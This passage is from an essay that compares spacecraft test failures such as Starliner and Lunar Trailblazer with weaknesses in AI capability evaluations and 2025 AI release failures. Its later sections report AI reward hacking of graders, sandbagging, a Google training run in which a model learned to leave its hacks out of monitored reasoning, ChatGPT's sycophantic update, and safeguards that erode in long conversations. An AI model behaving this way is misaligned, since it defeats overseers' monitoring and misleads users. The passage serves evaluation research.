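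Money does not fully explain the failure. The probe was a NASA "Class D" mission, a low-cost category in which the agency accepts more risk, and by late 2024 nobody at Lockheed Martin was working on it full time. Yet the company finished assembly and testing with reserves unspent, then paused for about six weeks before launch to save money. The board found no request to use those reserves. The team was working on problems it already knew about, mostly in hardware, and nobody had listed the phasing test as a problem. Scott Hubbard, a former director of NASA's Ames Research Center, told NPR that Class D should mean a risk of less precise science, not of losing the whole mission.

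### Starliner

Boeing built the Starliner capsule to take NASA's astronauts to the International Space Station. Its first flight, in December 2019, carried no crew. Before launch, the capsule took its mission time from the rocket, but the value it got was about 11 hours off. After it separated from the rocket, its software was therefore at the wrong point in the flight plan and, according to NASASpaceflight (2026), could not determine when to start the burn that would put the capsule into orbit. The thrusters fired far too often and used up much of the fuel, and ten of them failed. Starliner landed safely but never reached the station.

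Boeing had tested the software in separate segments instead of in one run from launch to docking, which would have taken more than a day. A test that begins after the capsule leaves the rocket needs a starting clock time, and if the testers supply the right one, the fault cannot appear. The trade magazine R&D World links the failure to inadequate end-to-end simulation and reports 80 corrective actions afterward.

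The thruster problems lasted much longer than the clock problem. In 2021, 13 of the capsule's 24 oxidiser valves stuck shut during a countdown test, and Boeing postponed the second flight. When Starliner flew without a crew in May 2022, it reached the station, but three thrusters failed on the way. In June 2024 it carried two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on a mission planned to last one or two weeks. Five thrusters failed as it approached the station, and for a time the crew could not move the capsule forward or fully control where it pointed. The crew and ground controllers recovered four thrusters and docked. NASA brought the capsule back empty in September, and the astronauts came home in another company's capsule in March 2025.

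#### What NASA's investigation found

On February 19, 2026, NASA released an independent investigation of the crewed flight. It mainly concerned how far the capsule's hardware had been qualified and how NASA and Boeing had dealt with the earlier anomalies.

The Space Review's *We failed them* quotes the investigators' finding that the thrusters' temperatures in use "could exceed qualification limits". Tests had shown this risk before the first flight in 2019. NASA nevertheless accepted the risk of thruster trouble on the crewed flight "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues". The investigators thought this acceptance misrepresented how serious the problem was.

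In a letter to staff, which NASASpaceflight reproduces in part, NASA administrator Jared Isaacman criticised the inquiries into the two uncrewed flights. He wrote that they had often stopped at the immediate cause and applied a fix, or "accepted the issue as an unexplained anomaly", and that in some cases they had got even the immediate cause wrong.

An unexplained failure on one flight is a warning about the next. Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning about unbroken runs of success also applies to runs of failure. After thrusters failed on both of the first two flights, it gives a three in four chance of failures on the third. This is only a rough guide, because the clock error had overworked the thrusters on the first flight. The clock error also gave people a reason to discount that flight's ten failures, but they should have looked again after the second flight, when three thrusters failed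 without any clock error.

Nobody had yet established the root cause when the investigation report came out. SpaceQ (2026) lists the most probable direct causes as oxidiser that partly vaporised, Teflon seals that deformed and restricted the flow, and guidance software that placed heavy demands on the thrusters. R&D World suggests that firing the thrusters under manual control made the overheating worse, but the investigators concluded that manual piloting had not specifically contributed.

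They also found a fault that nobody had knowingly accepted. NASA required the capsule to be able to leave orbit after two propulsion failures, but the design had lacked this protection since early in development. Engineers discovered the omission only shortly before the crewed launch.

NASA classified the flight as a "Type A mishap", a category that includes the loss of the space shuttles but can also include an uncrewed accident that costs more than $2 million. Another thruster failed on the empty capsule's way home, leaving only one to control movement about that axis. The investigators concluded that if the last one had failed with astronauts on board, the crew would have died.

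People accepted so much risk partly because NASA wanted two companies able to carry astronauts, a goal it acknowledged had influenced engineering decisions. The schedule added pressure, since the next planned launch was less than six months away for a total of 41 months in the five years before the crewed flight. While the capsule was docked at the station, some of those debating its return felt that NASA's engineers had to prove it unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe.

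### The normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar pattern in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, past rubber seals called O-rings. The design was meant to keep gas from ever reaching these seals, but from 1981 onwards engineers found damaged seals after some flights. Each time, they analysed the damage, decided the remaining margin was sufficient, and approved the next launch. They came to expect damage that would once have stopped the programme.

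Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. People depart from their own standard, nothing terrible happens, and they treat the departure as the new standard. She thought the managers had mostly followed the procedures and had not knowingly gambled with lives. Each decision looked reasonable compared with the one before it. This makes the problem harder to catch, because an inspector looking for broken rules might not find any.

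The idea is easy to overuse in hindsight, because every large project flies with some odd results that are not fully explained, and most of those flights end well. To be useful, the idea needs conditions that someone could check before an accident: a limit was stated, people exceeded it more than once, and each time they accepted this without new evidence that it was safe.

Starliner's thrusters come close to meeting these conditions. They had stated temperature limits, tests showed that they might exceed those limits, and thrusters failed on two flights before NASA put people on board. The comparison with Challenger is imperfect because Vaughan described a group that had come to believe the seals were acceptable. The Space Review quotes people who remembered yelling in the meetings about Starliner's return, and one who compared dissent to "pushing a rock uphill". These people saw the problem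 but could not get others to act on it, at least once the capsule was in orbit.

Vaughan's account explains half of the Lunar Trailblazer failure. During assembly, engineers kept seeing communication errors and power supply resets. They recorded each one, but the response varied from reset to reset, and the team decided to let the spacecraft's fault software handle them. Lockheed Martin's leaders went into the final readiness review with 11 failures with unconfirmed causes, and accepted them because the mission was Class D. Vaughan's account doesn't explain the sign error, because nobody had watched the flight software turn the panels the wrong way and grown used to it.

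CrowdStrike's account mentions no earlier crash or warning that the company might have learned to ignore. The company wrote that account itself, but the fault it describes could do nothing until a rule used the 21st field, so it would not have produced any warnings. Vaughan's idea fits Volkswagen worst of all. The company hid its software from regulators and pleaded guilty to a crime, although some employees may well have come to regard the software as normal. Vaughan studied people who believed they were meeting their standard, and calling fraud "normalised" makes it sound more innocent than it was.

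### Skipped tests and accepted warnings

These failures differ in how much people knew beforehand:

| Failure | What people knew or had planned | Main reason the fault got through |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | People at the company knew that the software detected tests | Concealment |
| Starliner's clock, 2019 | Boeing had tested the software only in segments | No end-to-end test |
| CrowdStrike | Nothing, according to the company | Ignorance |
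| Lunar Trailblazer's panels | The phasing test was on the list of tests not to drop | Skipped test |
| Lunar Trailblazer's power resets | Engineers had seen them on the ground | Accepted warning |
| Starliner's thrusters, 2024 | Thrusters had failed on both earlier flights | Accepted warning |

Only CrowdStrike's failure clearly came from ignorance of the flaw, and even there, releasing the update in stages, a standard precaution, would have limited the damage. In most of the other cases, somebody already knew the crucial fact or had planned a test that would have revealed it. The same was true of some earlier failures. JPL's engineers never repeated the spoiled test of Mars Polar Lander's legs, and the US Army had the Israeli data on the Patriot's clock two weeks before the attack on Dhahran.

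A skipped test is most dangerous when people think it was done. Engineers who know they have no evidence about the panels can look for some, or watch the panels closely after launch. Lunar Trailblazer's team had successfully tested the motors, but no list showed what that test left out. The same can happen when a team runs a test with old software, splits it into segments, or replaces the part that matters with a wildcard, because the recorded pass is then for something slightly different from what will fly.

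A different problem arises when a test gives a valid warning and managers wrongly decide to accept the risk. Each uneventful flight makes it easier to accept the risk again, although the flight may have shown only that some safety margin remained. More testing helps little if the people in charge have already decided how to interpret the results. Someone whose success does not depend on launching must be able to stop the launch until the warning is explained. Witnesses in the Starliner investigation believed that the programme's managers could succeed only if the capsule flew.

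Projects sometimes have to accept a risk that they cannot afford to remove, but Melito's board held that "to assess and accept the risk, you must understand the risk". If understanding it would cost too much or take too long, the board wanted everyone involved to treat the risk as unquantified. By that standard, NASA could still have flown Starliner, but it would have had to call the thrusters an unknown danger rather than an acceptable one.

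## 2023 to 2026: tests for dangerous AI capabilities, and why they can read too low

Starliner's managers discounted a warning they had, but a badly run test for dangerous AI capabilities may produce no warning at all. A loose wire in a spacecraft test rig usually makes the spacecraft appear to fail, so engineers look for the reason. A broken tool or confusing instruction in an AI test also makes the model fail, but the testers then record that it lacks a dangerous ability. Many testing mistakes lead to this reassuring result, which gives nobody a reason to investigate.

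### How the tests began

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a non-profit called the Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could copy itself, earn money and rent computers to run on. Shevlane and colleagues recount that the testers had GPT-4 write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. OpenAI and its outside testers also tested how skilled the model was at cyberattacks and whether it could buy certain chemicals.

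Shevlane and colleagues wanted to make such tests routine. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including weapons acquisition, deception and building other AI systems. They proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient to cause extreme harm, assuming it was misused or misaligned. They recommended that developers test weaker models before a large training run, test again at intervals during it, and pause if the results were alarming enough.

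Companies soon wrote similar rules into their own policies. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. These safety frameworks set capability thresholds and the precautions that go with them. Britain set up a government institute to test advanced models in November 2023, and the United States announced one at the same time. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, though most of these commitments are still voluntary.

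The frameworks have affected releases. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They treated an inconclusive test as a reason for caution, whereas in the debate over Starliner's return some engineers felt they had to prove the capsule unsafe.

### One evaluation, step by step

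The cybersecurity chapter of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) starts with threat models, then assesses the model against a capability threshold, and goes on to elicitation and testing by outsiders. The details vary between companies, but a simplified evaluation might go like this:

1. The team describes a threat, such as a small criminal group using the model to break into company networks.
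2. It chooses tasks that stand in for the crime. It might set up 50 practice servers, each with a known security flaw, and hide a secret code on each one.
3. It builds a scaffold that lets the model type commands, read the results and keep notes.
4. It decides how many attempts the model gets at each server and how much computing each attempt may use.
5. A program grades each attempt by checking whether the model has reported the correct code.
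6. The team compares the score with a threshold it set in advance. If the threshold is 20 percent and the model scores 12, the team concludes that the model is below the dangerous level.

Each of these steps could have lowered the score to 12. The scaffold may cut off long outputs just before the line the model needs. The grader may reject a correct code because the model added a full stop. The model may also refuse to attack the server, which scores zero, just as a failure does. Shevlane and colleagues warn that tests at the end of a long development process may reveal little about the underlying model, especially if the company has trained it to be safe. Someone who stole the weights might be able to train the refusals away.

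### How many attempts

Suppose a model breaks into a server in 2 percent of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.98^10, or about 82 percent, so it has about an 18 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Over 100 attempts, that chance rises to about 87 percent.

A team that stops after ten attempts will most likely see no success and may conclude that the model can't do the task. It would need about 149 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. Ten failures don't rule out even a much more capable model, since one that succeeds a quarter of the time would fail all ten attempts about 6 percent of the time. Attackers can keep trying for as long as they can pay for the computing.

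Extra attempts help an attacker only if the attacker can tell which one worked. Someone breaking into a server knows at once, but someone following a model's instructions for making a toxin may need weeks to discover a mistake, and each failure uses up materials and risks drawing attention. For that kind of task, the success rate on a single attempt is more relevant.

The attempts also have to be independent. An average success rate of 2 percent across 50 servers could mean that the model has a 2 percent chance against every server, or that it always breaks into one and never into the other 49. With 100 attempts at each server, it would break into about 43 of them in the first case and still only one in the second. Both cases have the same average, so testers should publish the results for each task as well.

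### What weak elicitation hides

Weak elicitation leaves a gap between what a model does in a test and what it could do. Shevlane and colleagues give an early example. OpenAI's GPT-3 had been available for many months when researchers showed that, with no change to its weights, it did significantly better on some problems if the prompt led it to write out its reasoning step by step. Anyone who had tested it earlier would have underestimated its ability on those problems without any way of knowing it.

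A test that tightly limits a model's computing power may also understate what the product on sale can do. Bengio and colleagues report that letting models use more computing power to write intermediate steps before answering has produced particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software and science.

Scaffolds matter as well. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) report in *Frontier Lag* that the evaluation group METR found better elicitation made much more difference on some agentic tasks than moving to a newer version of the model. The effect may shrink as models improve, because a strong model can work around a clumsy scaffold. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which used a set of general assistant tasks, set out to test the hypotheses that the best and worst scaffolds would differ by at least 10 percentage points for at least one model, and that the gaps would be smaller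 for the strongest models.

Gringras and Salahshoor also estimated how several weak settings could combine. They began with Claude Opus 4.6, which solved 80.8 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. They then made the test weaker in nine steps and ended at 9.9 percent. The first four steps were:

| What they made weaker | Share of the score that remained | Change of model in the same step |
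|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 90% | Opus 4.6 to Opus 4 |
| Model tier | 88% | Opus 4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Scaffold | 53% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Tools | 69% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o |

The total is only an illustration because, as the last column shows, every step also swapped the model. The 53 percent for the scaffold therefore includes the effect of an older Claude. Gringras and Salahshoor took only the first three figures from measured results and estimated the other six. Their simpler calculation is sounder. If nine settings each keep 90 percent of a model's performance, and the losses are independent, only 39 percent is left, so a team could make nine small, defensible compromises and miss most of what the model can do.

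Some frameworks try to prevent this by setting a standard for elicitation effort. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that requires elicitation to match the resources of the attackers the company is worried about, including fine-tuning (further training on the task) and teams of several agents. The reviewers gave it 75 percent on this point. They wanted to know what resources the company assumed attackers had and how much computing it would use for fine-tuning.

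But if testers only match today's attackers, they leave none of the margin that engineers look for when they qualify a spacecraft part. People will run a released model with better scaffolds than existed when its developer tested it, and Shevlane and colleagues point out that it may also use other AI models that do not exist yet. If a company has released the weights, it can't withdraw them when these tools appear. It would be safer to elicit more of the model's capabilities than any current attacker could, or to set the threshold well below the dangerous level.

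### Outdated models in academic studies

Governments, doctors and lawyers often learn about AI from academic studies rather than from developers' system cards. Gringras and Salahshoor audited 18,574 such papers, published between 2022 and early 2026, to measure how far the tested models were behind the best ones available at the time of the test. They used an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks and on which GPT-5 scores 150.

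The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about four points a year. In the first quarter of 2026, papers still relied most often on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Yet about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the particular model.

The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers do not say when they ran their tests. Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. When they varied this assumption, the median gap fell from 14.84 points at zero days to 3.83 at 365 days. It was 3.52 points among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index. There is a lag, but for papers that report test dates it may be about a third of the headline figure.

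Papers rarely reported the settings they used. Where the full text was available, only 21 percent of papers on models with an optional reasoning mode stated whether it was on, and fewer than 6 percent of papers on models that can use tools stated whether the model had access to any. A reader who learns that "AI" failed at diagnosis often cannot find out whether the model was allowed to look anything up.

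Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the studies with newer models, so they can't say how many conclusions would change. They also checked whether papers with negative conclusions used models further behind the frontier, and found no sign of it. That makes it less likely that researchers picked weak models to get the result they wanted. Slow publication and the cost of access could explain the lag instead. Whatever the cause, a policymaker who relies on this literature will tend to underestimate current models.

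### Faulty graders

Even with strong elicitation, a score is unreliable if the program that grades the test is flawed. In 2025 Zhu and colleagues examined tests for AI agents in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. In one of them, τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline. Some of its tasks require the agent to refuse the customer's request and leave the booking records unchanged. The grader compared the records before and after, so an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline tasks.

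That error makes a model look more capable than it is. The opposite error is more worrying in a safety test, and OpenAI found many examples in February 2026 when it audited SWE-bench Verified. It examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. About 59 percent of them, or 82 problems, had serious faults in the problem description or in the tests that judge the answer, and some of these tests rejected code that worked. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because OpenAI chose hard problems to audit. But those 82 problems alone make up 16 percent of the benchmark, and a capable model could lose marks on them because of their faults.

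In the practice-server evaluation, a grader that rejected 40 percent of correct answers would turn a true success rate of 20 percent into the reported 12. Running more attempts would narrow the uncertainty around 12 percent without correcting the error. Testers can check the grader by giving it answers they already know to be right, wrong or empty. They should also read some failed attempts to see what went wrong.

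A benchmark can also grade answers correctly without measuring the ability it is named for. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences for this problem and recommended eight design changes, according to Gringras and Salahshoor. Benchmark questions can also leak. An earlier audit of 255 studies found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark samples to OpenAI's models within a year by typing them into ChatGPT. If a company trains on those conversations, its next model may have memorized the answers.

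Some models also look for weaknesses in the grader. Asked to make a program pass its tests, a model may write code that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. Researchers call this reward hacking. In one set of eight environments with such loopholes, covering both coding and other tasks, all the leading models exploited them to some extent, Grok 4 most often and the Claude models least. Reward hacking raises a score, so a capability test may read too high on some tasks and too low on others. Nobody should expect the errors to cancel out. (Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, can only lower it.)

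### Google's accidental penalty

Reward hacking is easier to catch when a model writes about it. Many current models reason in text before they answer, and a monitor that reads this text may find a plain statement that the model intends to cheat. In October 2026 Google described what happened when a training penalty for cheating was accidentally applied to that written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures from the company's report on Gemini 4 Argon:

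| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words related to hacking in the model's reasoning | down 61% |
| Features of its solutions associated with hacking | up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Judging the model by its reasoning would have been misleading, because the problem would have seemed to shrink during training. Suppose the model made 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent. If the 26 percent rise in suspicious features reflects an equal rise in hacks, it made 126 at the end, about 46 of them silent. The number that a monitor could have found by reading the reasoning would have fallen from 89 to about 80, while the total rose by a quarter.

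Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty no longer covered the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the omissions. The main run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply to larger runs. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the experiment as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

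The accident resembles the Hubble mirror, which technicians polished to match a faulty instrument and then inspected with the same one. Google's training also shaped the model to satisfy a measurement that people wanted to use for inspection. But Hubble's instrument was wrong from the start, while the model's reasoning was a fairly good instrument, revealing almost nine hacks in ten, until training acted on it, so calibrating it beforehand would not have helped.

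In both cases a second measurement exposed the error. Google had one because it also examined the finished solutions, which the model could not make look innocent by leaving out a few words. The same distinction matters for reports of progress. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Such a drop is strong evidence of progress if the testers inspected the models' work, but much weaker evidence if they relied on what the models wrote about it.

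### Testing something without a specification

An engineer could object that the comparison with spacecraft is mistaken. Every part of Ariane 5's inertial unit had a specification and a designer, but a language model is produced by training and has neither. Some of its abilities surprise the people who trained it, so there may be no requirement for a test to check.

The objection is right about several things. When a spacecraft test fails, engineers can trace the cause through the drawings, and they can search the code for variables that might overflow. Nobody can yet read a model's weights that way, so Leveson's preferred approach of arguing for safety from the design mostly can't be used on the model itself. Testers also can't work through a list of the model's functions, because they are partly trying to find out what those functions are. And one model's good record is weak evidence about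 the next, since retraining can change abilities that nobody meant to change.

The engineering failures are still relevant to AI. Few of them happened because a part violated its specification. Ariane 5's inertial unit shut itself down as specified, and Mars Polar Lander's software followed a specification from which someone had dropped a requirement. Engineers wrongly inferred from passed tests that the flight would go well, and AI developers make the same kind of inference about deployment. If anything, they rely on it more, because they have so little design evidence to fall back on.

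Other industries also test things that nobody fully designed. Shevlane and colleagues mention food and drugs among the products whose safety rules rely on such assessments. A chemist can specify a molecule but not its side effects, so drug companies look for those in trials and keep monitoring for them after the drug goes on sale. In this respect, a new drug resembles a language model more than a rocket does, although a drug can't detect whether it is in a trial or in ordinary use.

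The test equipment does have a specification. People write the tasks, scaffolds and graders, and can check them like any other software. A grader that rejects correct answers is an ordinary bug, which people can fix without a theory of how the model works.

The difference is greatest in repairs. Engineers corrected the touchdown fault in Mars Polar Lander's successor with one line of code. A developer that discovers its model can help with cyberattacks can't remove the ability that way. It can retrain the model and repeat the whole test campaign, or leave the ability in place and add filters around it. The developer can write a specification for the filters, including a list of what they must block, and testers can try to get past them before release.

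## 2025: AI releases that passed their tests and failed in use

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each released changes that had passed their usual tests, then withdrew them after users noticed problems. An update made ChatGPT sycophantic, and faulty servers degraded some answers from Anthropic's Claude models. OpenAI also acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

Companies that build products on AI models have the same problem. *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) cites surveys by the trade publication VentureBeat, which found that 42 to 52 percent of firms that tested AI features before release had shipped one in the past year that passed and later failed. The figures are self-reported. OpenAI and Anthropic published much fuller accounts of what went wrong.

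### ChatGPT's flattering update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites user reports, including one that ChatGPT endorsed a decision to stop taking medication. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

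OpenAI shapes a model's behaviour with reward signals, which score its answers during training and make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Its developers test many small adjustments separately, then combine them in one model. This update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, among others. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

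Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 2 points above a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 1.2 points higher. With only one new signal added, the honest answer still scores 0.8 points higher overall. With both, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points higher, so training pushes the model towards flattery. The real signals are more complicated, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

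Before the launch, OpenAI ran its standard question sets, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version and the company compared their reactions with those of other users. The group seemed to like the new version. But people often prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI judged the trial partly by the same kind of thumbs ratings it had just used in training. The Hubble mirror's makers had made a similar mistake when they checked the mirror with the same faulty device they had used to shape it.

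Another warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them said that the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the good results from its other tests. It launched the update, and later described this as "the wrong call".

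The update is only partly an example of an untested interaction. The changes passed separately and caused problems together, but OpenAI did test the combined model. It had no test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it.

The warning was also much vaguer than the one about Starliner's thrusters. A company that cancelled a launch whenever a tester felt uneasy would release very little. But OpenAI could have asked the testers what bothered them and written a quick test for it.

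Such a test was feasible, since testers can show a model the same bad poem twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and compare its verdicts. Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's dangerous-capability testing, thinks the company should definitely have had tests for sycophancy, but in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* he also asks what they would have shown. A model can be somewhat sycophantic and still be acceptable to its developer, so a score alone might not have stopped the launch. A comparison with the previous version would have been more useful, since users noticed the change within days. OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its launch tests and promised to block launches over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

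### Faults in Anthropic's servers

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip: Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Each needs its own software, and Anthropic wants users to get equally good answers from all of them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the faults that prevented this in August and September 2025:

- From August 5, a routing error sent about 0.8 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 29 a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic made this worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16 percent of requests.
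- From August 25, a wrong setting on the TPU servers occasionally gave a high probability to words that should have been very unlikely. Some people who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.
- In late August, new code for choosing the next word exposed a hidden fault on the TPUs, which sometimes discarded the most probable word.

The last of these began with a mismatch in numerical precision. To write each word, Claude calculates a probability for every candidate, discards the least likely ones and picks at random from the rest. It did these calculations in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits to make them faster.

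The 16-bit format keeps only two or three significant digits. For example, if two words have probabilities of 0.3001 and 0.3004, both round to 0.3008 in 16 bits and the words tie, but in 32 bits the second word ranks higher. Two steps of the program could therefore identify different words as the most probable, and sometimes the program dropped the most probable word from consideration.

Anthropic noticed the missing words in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers corrected the precision mismatch and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable words. For some model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests, the shortcut returned completely wrong results. If Skeel is right about the Patriot, its programmers also made a hidden inaccuracy dangerous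 by improving the arithmetic.

#### Why the evaluations missed them

Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks and released changes to small groups first. None of these checks showed the loss of quality that users were reporting. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a bad word in the middle of an answer may not change the final result. Anthropic admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

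Random variation in test scores could have hidden the routing error in its early weeks. Suppose a model answers 80 percent of a 500-question benchmark correctly, and 0.8 percent of its requests go to the wrong servers. Even if all the misrouted answers are wrong, the score drops by only 0.64 points. The score's standard error, which measures random variation, is about 1.8 points. A benchmark can detect a routing error only if its questions pass through the same routing as users' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

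An average also doesn't show that the fault affected some users more than others. Anthropic's system tended to keep a user on the same server, so some people received one bad answer after another while others saw nothing wrong. The complaints looked contradictory, and privacy rules limited which conversations the engineers could read to investigate them.

The precision problem was an interface mismatch, like the wrong units on Mars Climate Orbiter, because two steps that worked separately used different number formats. The other faults fit this description less well, since the strange characters came from a wrong setting and the shortcut was itself defective. The orbiter's thruster files were wrong every time, whereas the same prompt to Claude might work on one request and fail on the next.

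Some of the missing tests were easy to write. A program can look for Thai characters in answers to English questions, and Anthropic has added such a check. The faulty shortcut was much harder to catch. The same code gave correct results on an ordinary processor, and on the TPUs the fault could appear or disappear when engineers switched on their debugging tools. A reliable test would have needed to compare the shortcut with an exact calculation, on the real chips and under a realistic load. Anthropic now uses the exact calculation, which is only slightly slower.

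#### The same problem in 2026

Anthropic had similar trouble the following spring with Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes. One was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive.

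The faulty change passed code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It was a timing fault, much like the one in the WIRE satellite, whose chip malfunctioned only after several hours without power. The bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so testers who never waited that long didn't trigger it. They could have simulated the wait by moving the program's clock forward. An unrelated change to the display also hid the bug in most sessions.

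In another change, Anthropic told Claude to keep its answers short. The change passed several weeks of internal testing, but when Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3 percent drop. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use exactly the version that customers get, which applies the "test like you fly" rule to software.

### Safeguards in long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die, but after many messages it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI said that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer.

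Many safety tests consist of a single message and a single reply. Running more of them cannot reveal a failure that appears only after a hundred messages, just as short runs could not reveal the Patriot's clock error.

The Patriot's error grew at a steady rate, but nobody can calculate when a conversation will go wrong, because that depends on the model and on what people write, as well as how much they write. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), GPT-4o's score for detecting a crisis fell from 10 to 4 over eight turns with a simulated lonely retiree, while GPT-5-mini's stayed at 9.87. Users can start a new chat, as a Patriot crew could restart its computer, but doing so doesn't end a user's crisis.

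Longer tests were possible before OpenAI's statement. In May, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) used simulated conversations to test 15 models on six kinds of ordinary task. The models did 39 percent worse on average when the instructions arrived over several turns instead of all at once. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that by October the company had built a set of difficult long conversations and estimated that its latest models were over 95 percent reliable on them.

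Hostile users can exploit long conversations too. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), three openly available models mostly gave safe answers at first, but the share of safe answers fell as low as 15 percent when the user kept pressing.

#### The timing of help

Even a long test can mislead if evaluators report only the average result. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another AI model played a user drifting into delusion or conspiracy theories. In the ChatGPT interface, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred the user to outside help about equally often overall. But GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's increased until near the end, when the user probably needed them most.

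Kirgis and colleagues also tested the models through the API, the connection that programmers and most researchers use. GPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in the chat interface as through the API. Between August and October 2025, GPT-5's behaviour through the API changed from mostly harmful to mostly helpful, although the model name stayed the same. The exact ratios are uncertain because each combination of model and interface had only 14 conversations and the human graders agreed only moderately. Still, the differences are large enough to make an API test doubtful evidence about the product most people use.

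#### Scattered signs of distress

Length may matter less than how people reveal their troubles. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, worked with three mental health support workers in London. They wrote 21-turn conversations about everyday tasks, in which the user gave five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. For depression, these included poor sleep and loss of appetite. In one version all five signs came in the last message, and in the other they were scattered through the conversation. The table gives the percentage of final replies that met the support workers' standard:

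| Model | All signs in the last message | Signs scattered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97 | 87 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68 | 59 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59 | 3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 41 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39 | 6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26 | 4 |

The conversations were equally long in both versions, so length can't explain the difference. A tester who ended every long conversation with an obvious description of distress would have missed most of the problem.

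The standard was demanding, and GPT-5.5 did at least suggest some support in 71 percent of the scattered conversations. Peart and colleagues used the API with no system prompt and with the models' reasoning switched off, so ChatGPT may do better. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that new training had improved safe responses in long conversations by 50 percent in suicide and self-harm cases. Both results can be right, because OpenAI's work dealt with acute danger, while none of the signs Peart and colleagues used amounted to a crisis on its own.

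### Agents that lose track of a rule

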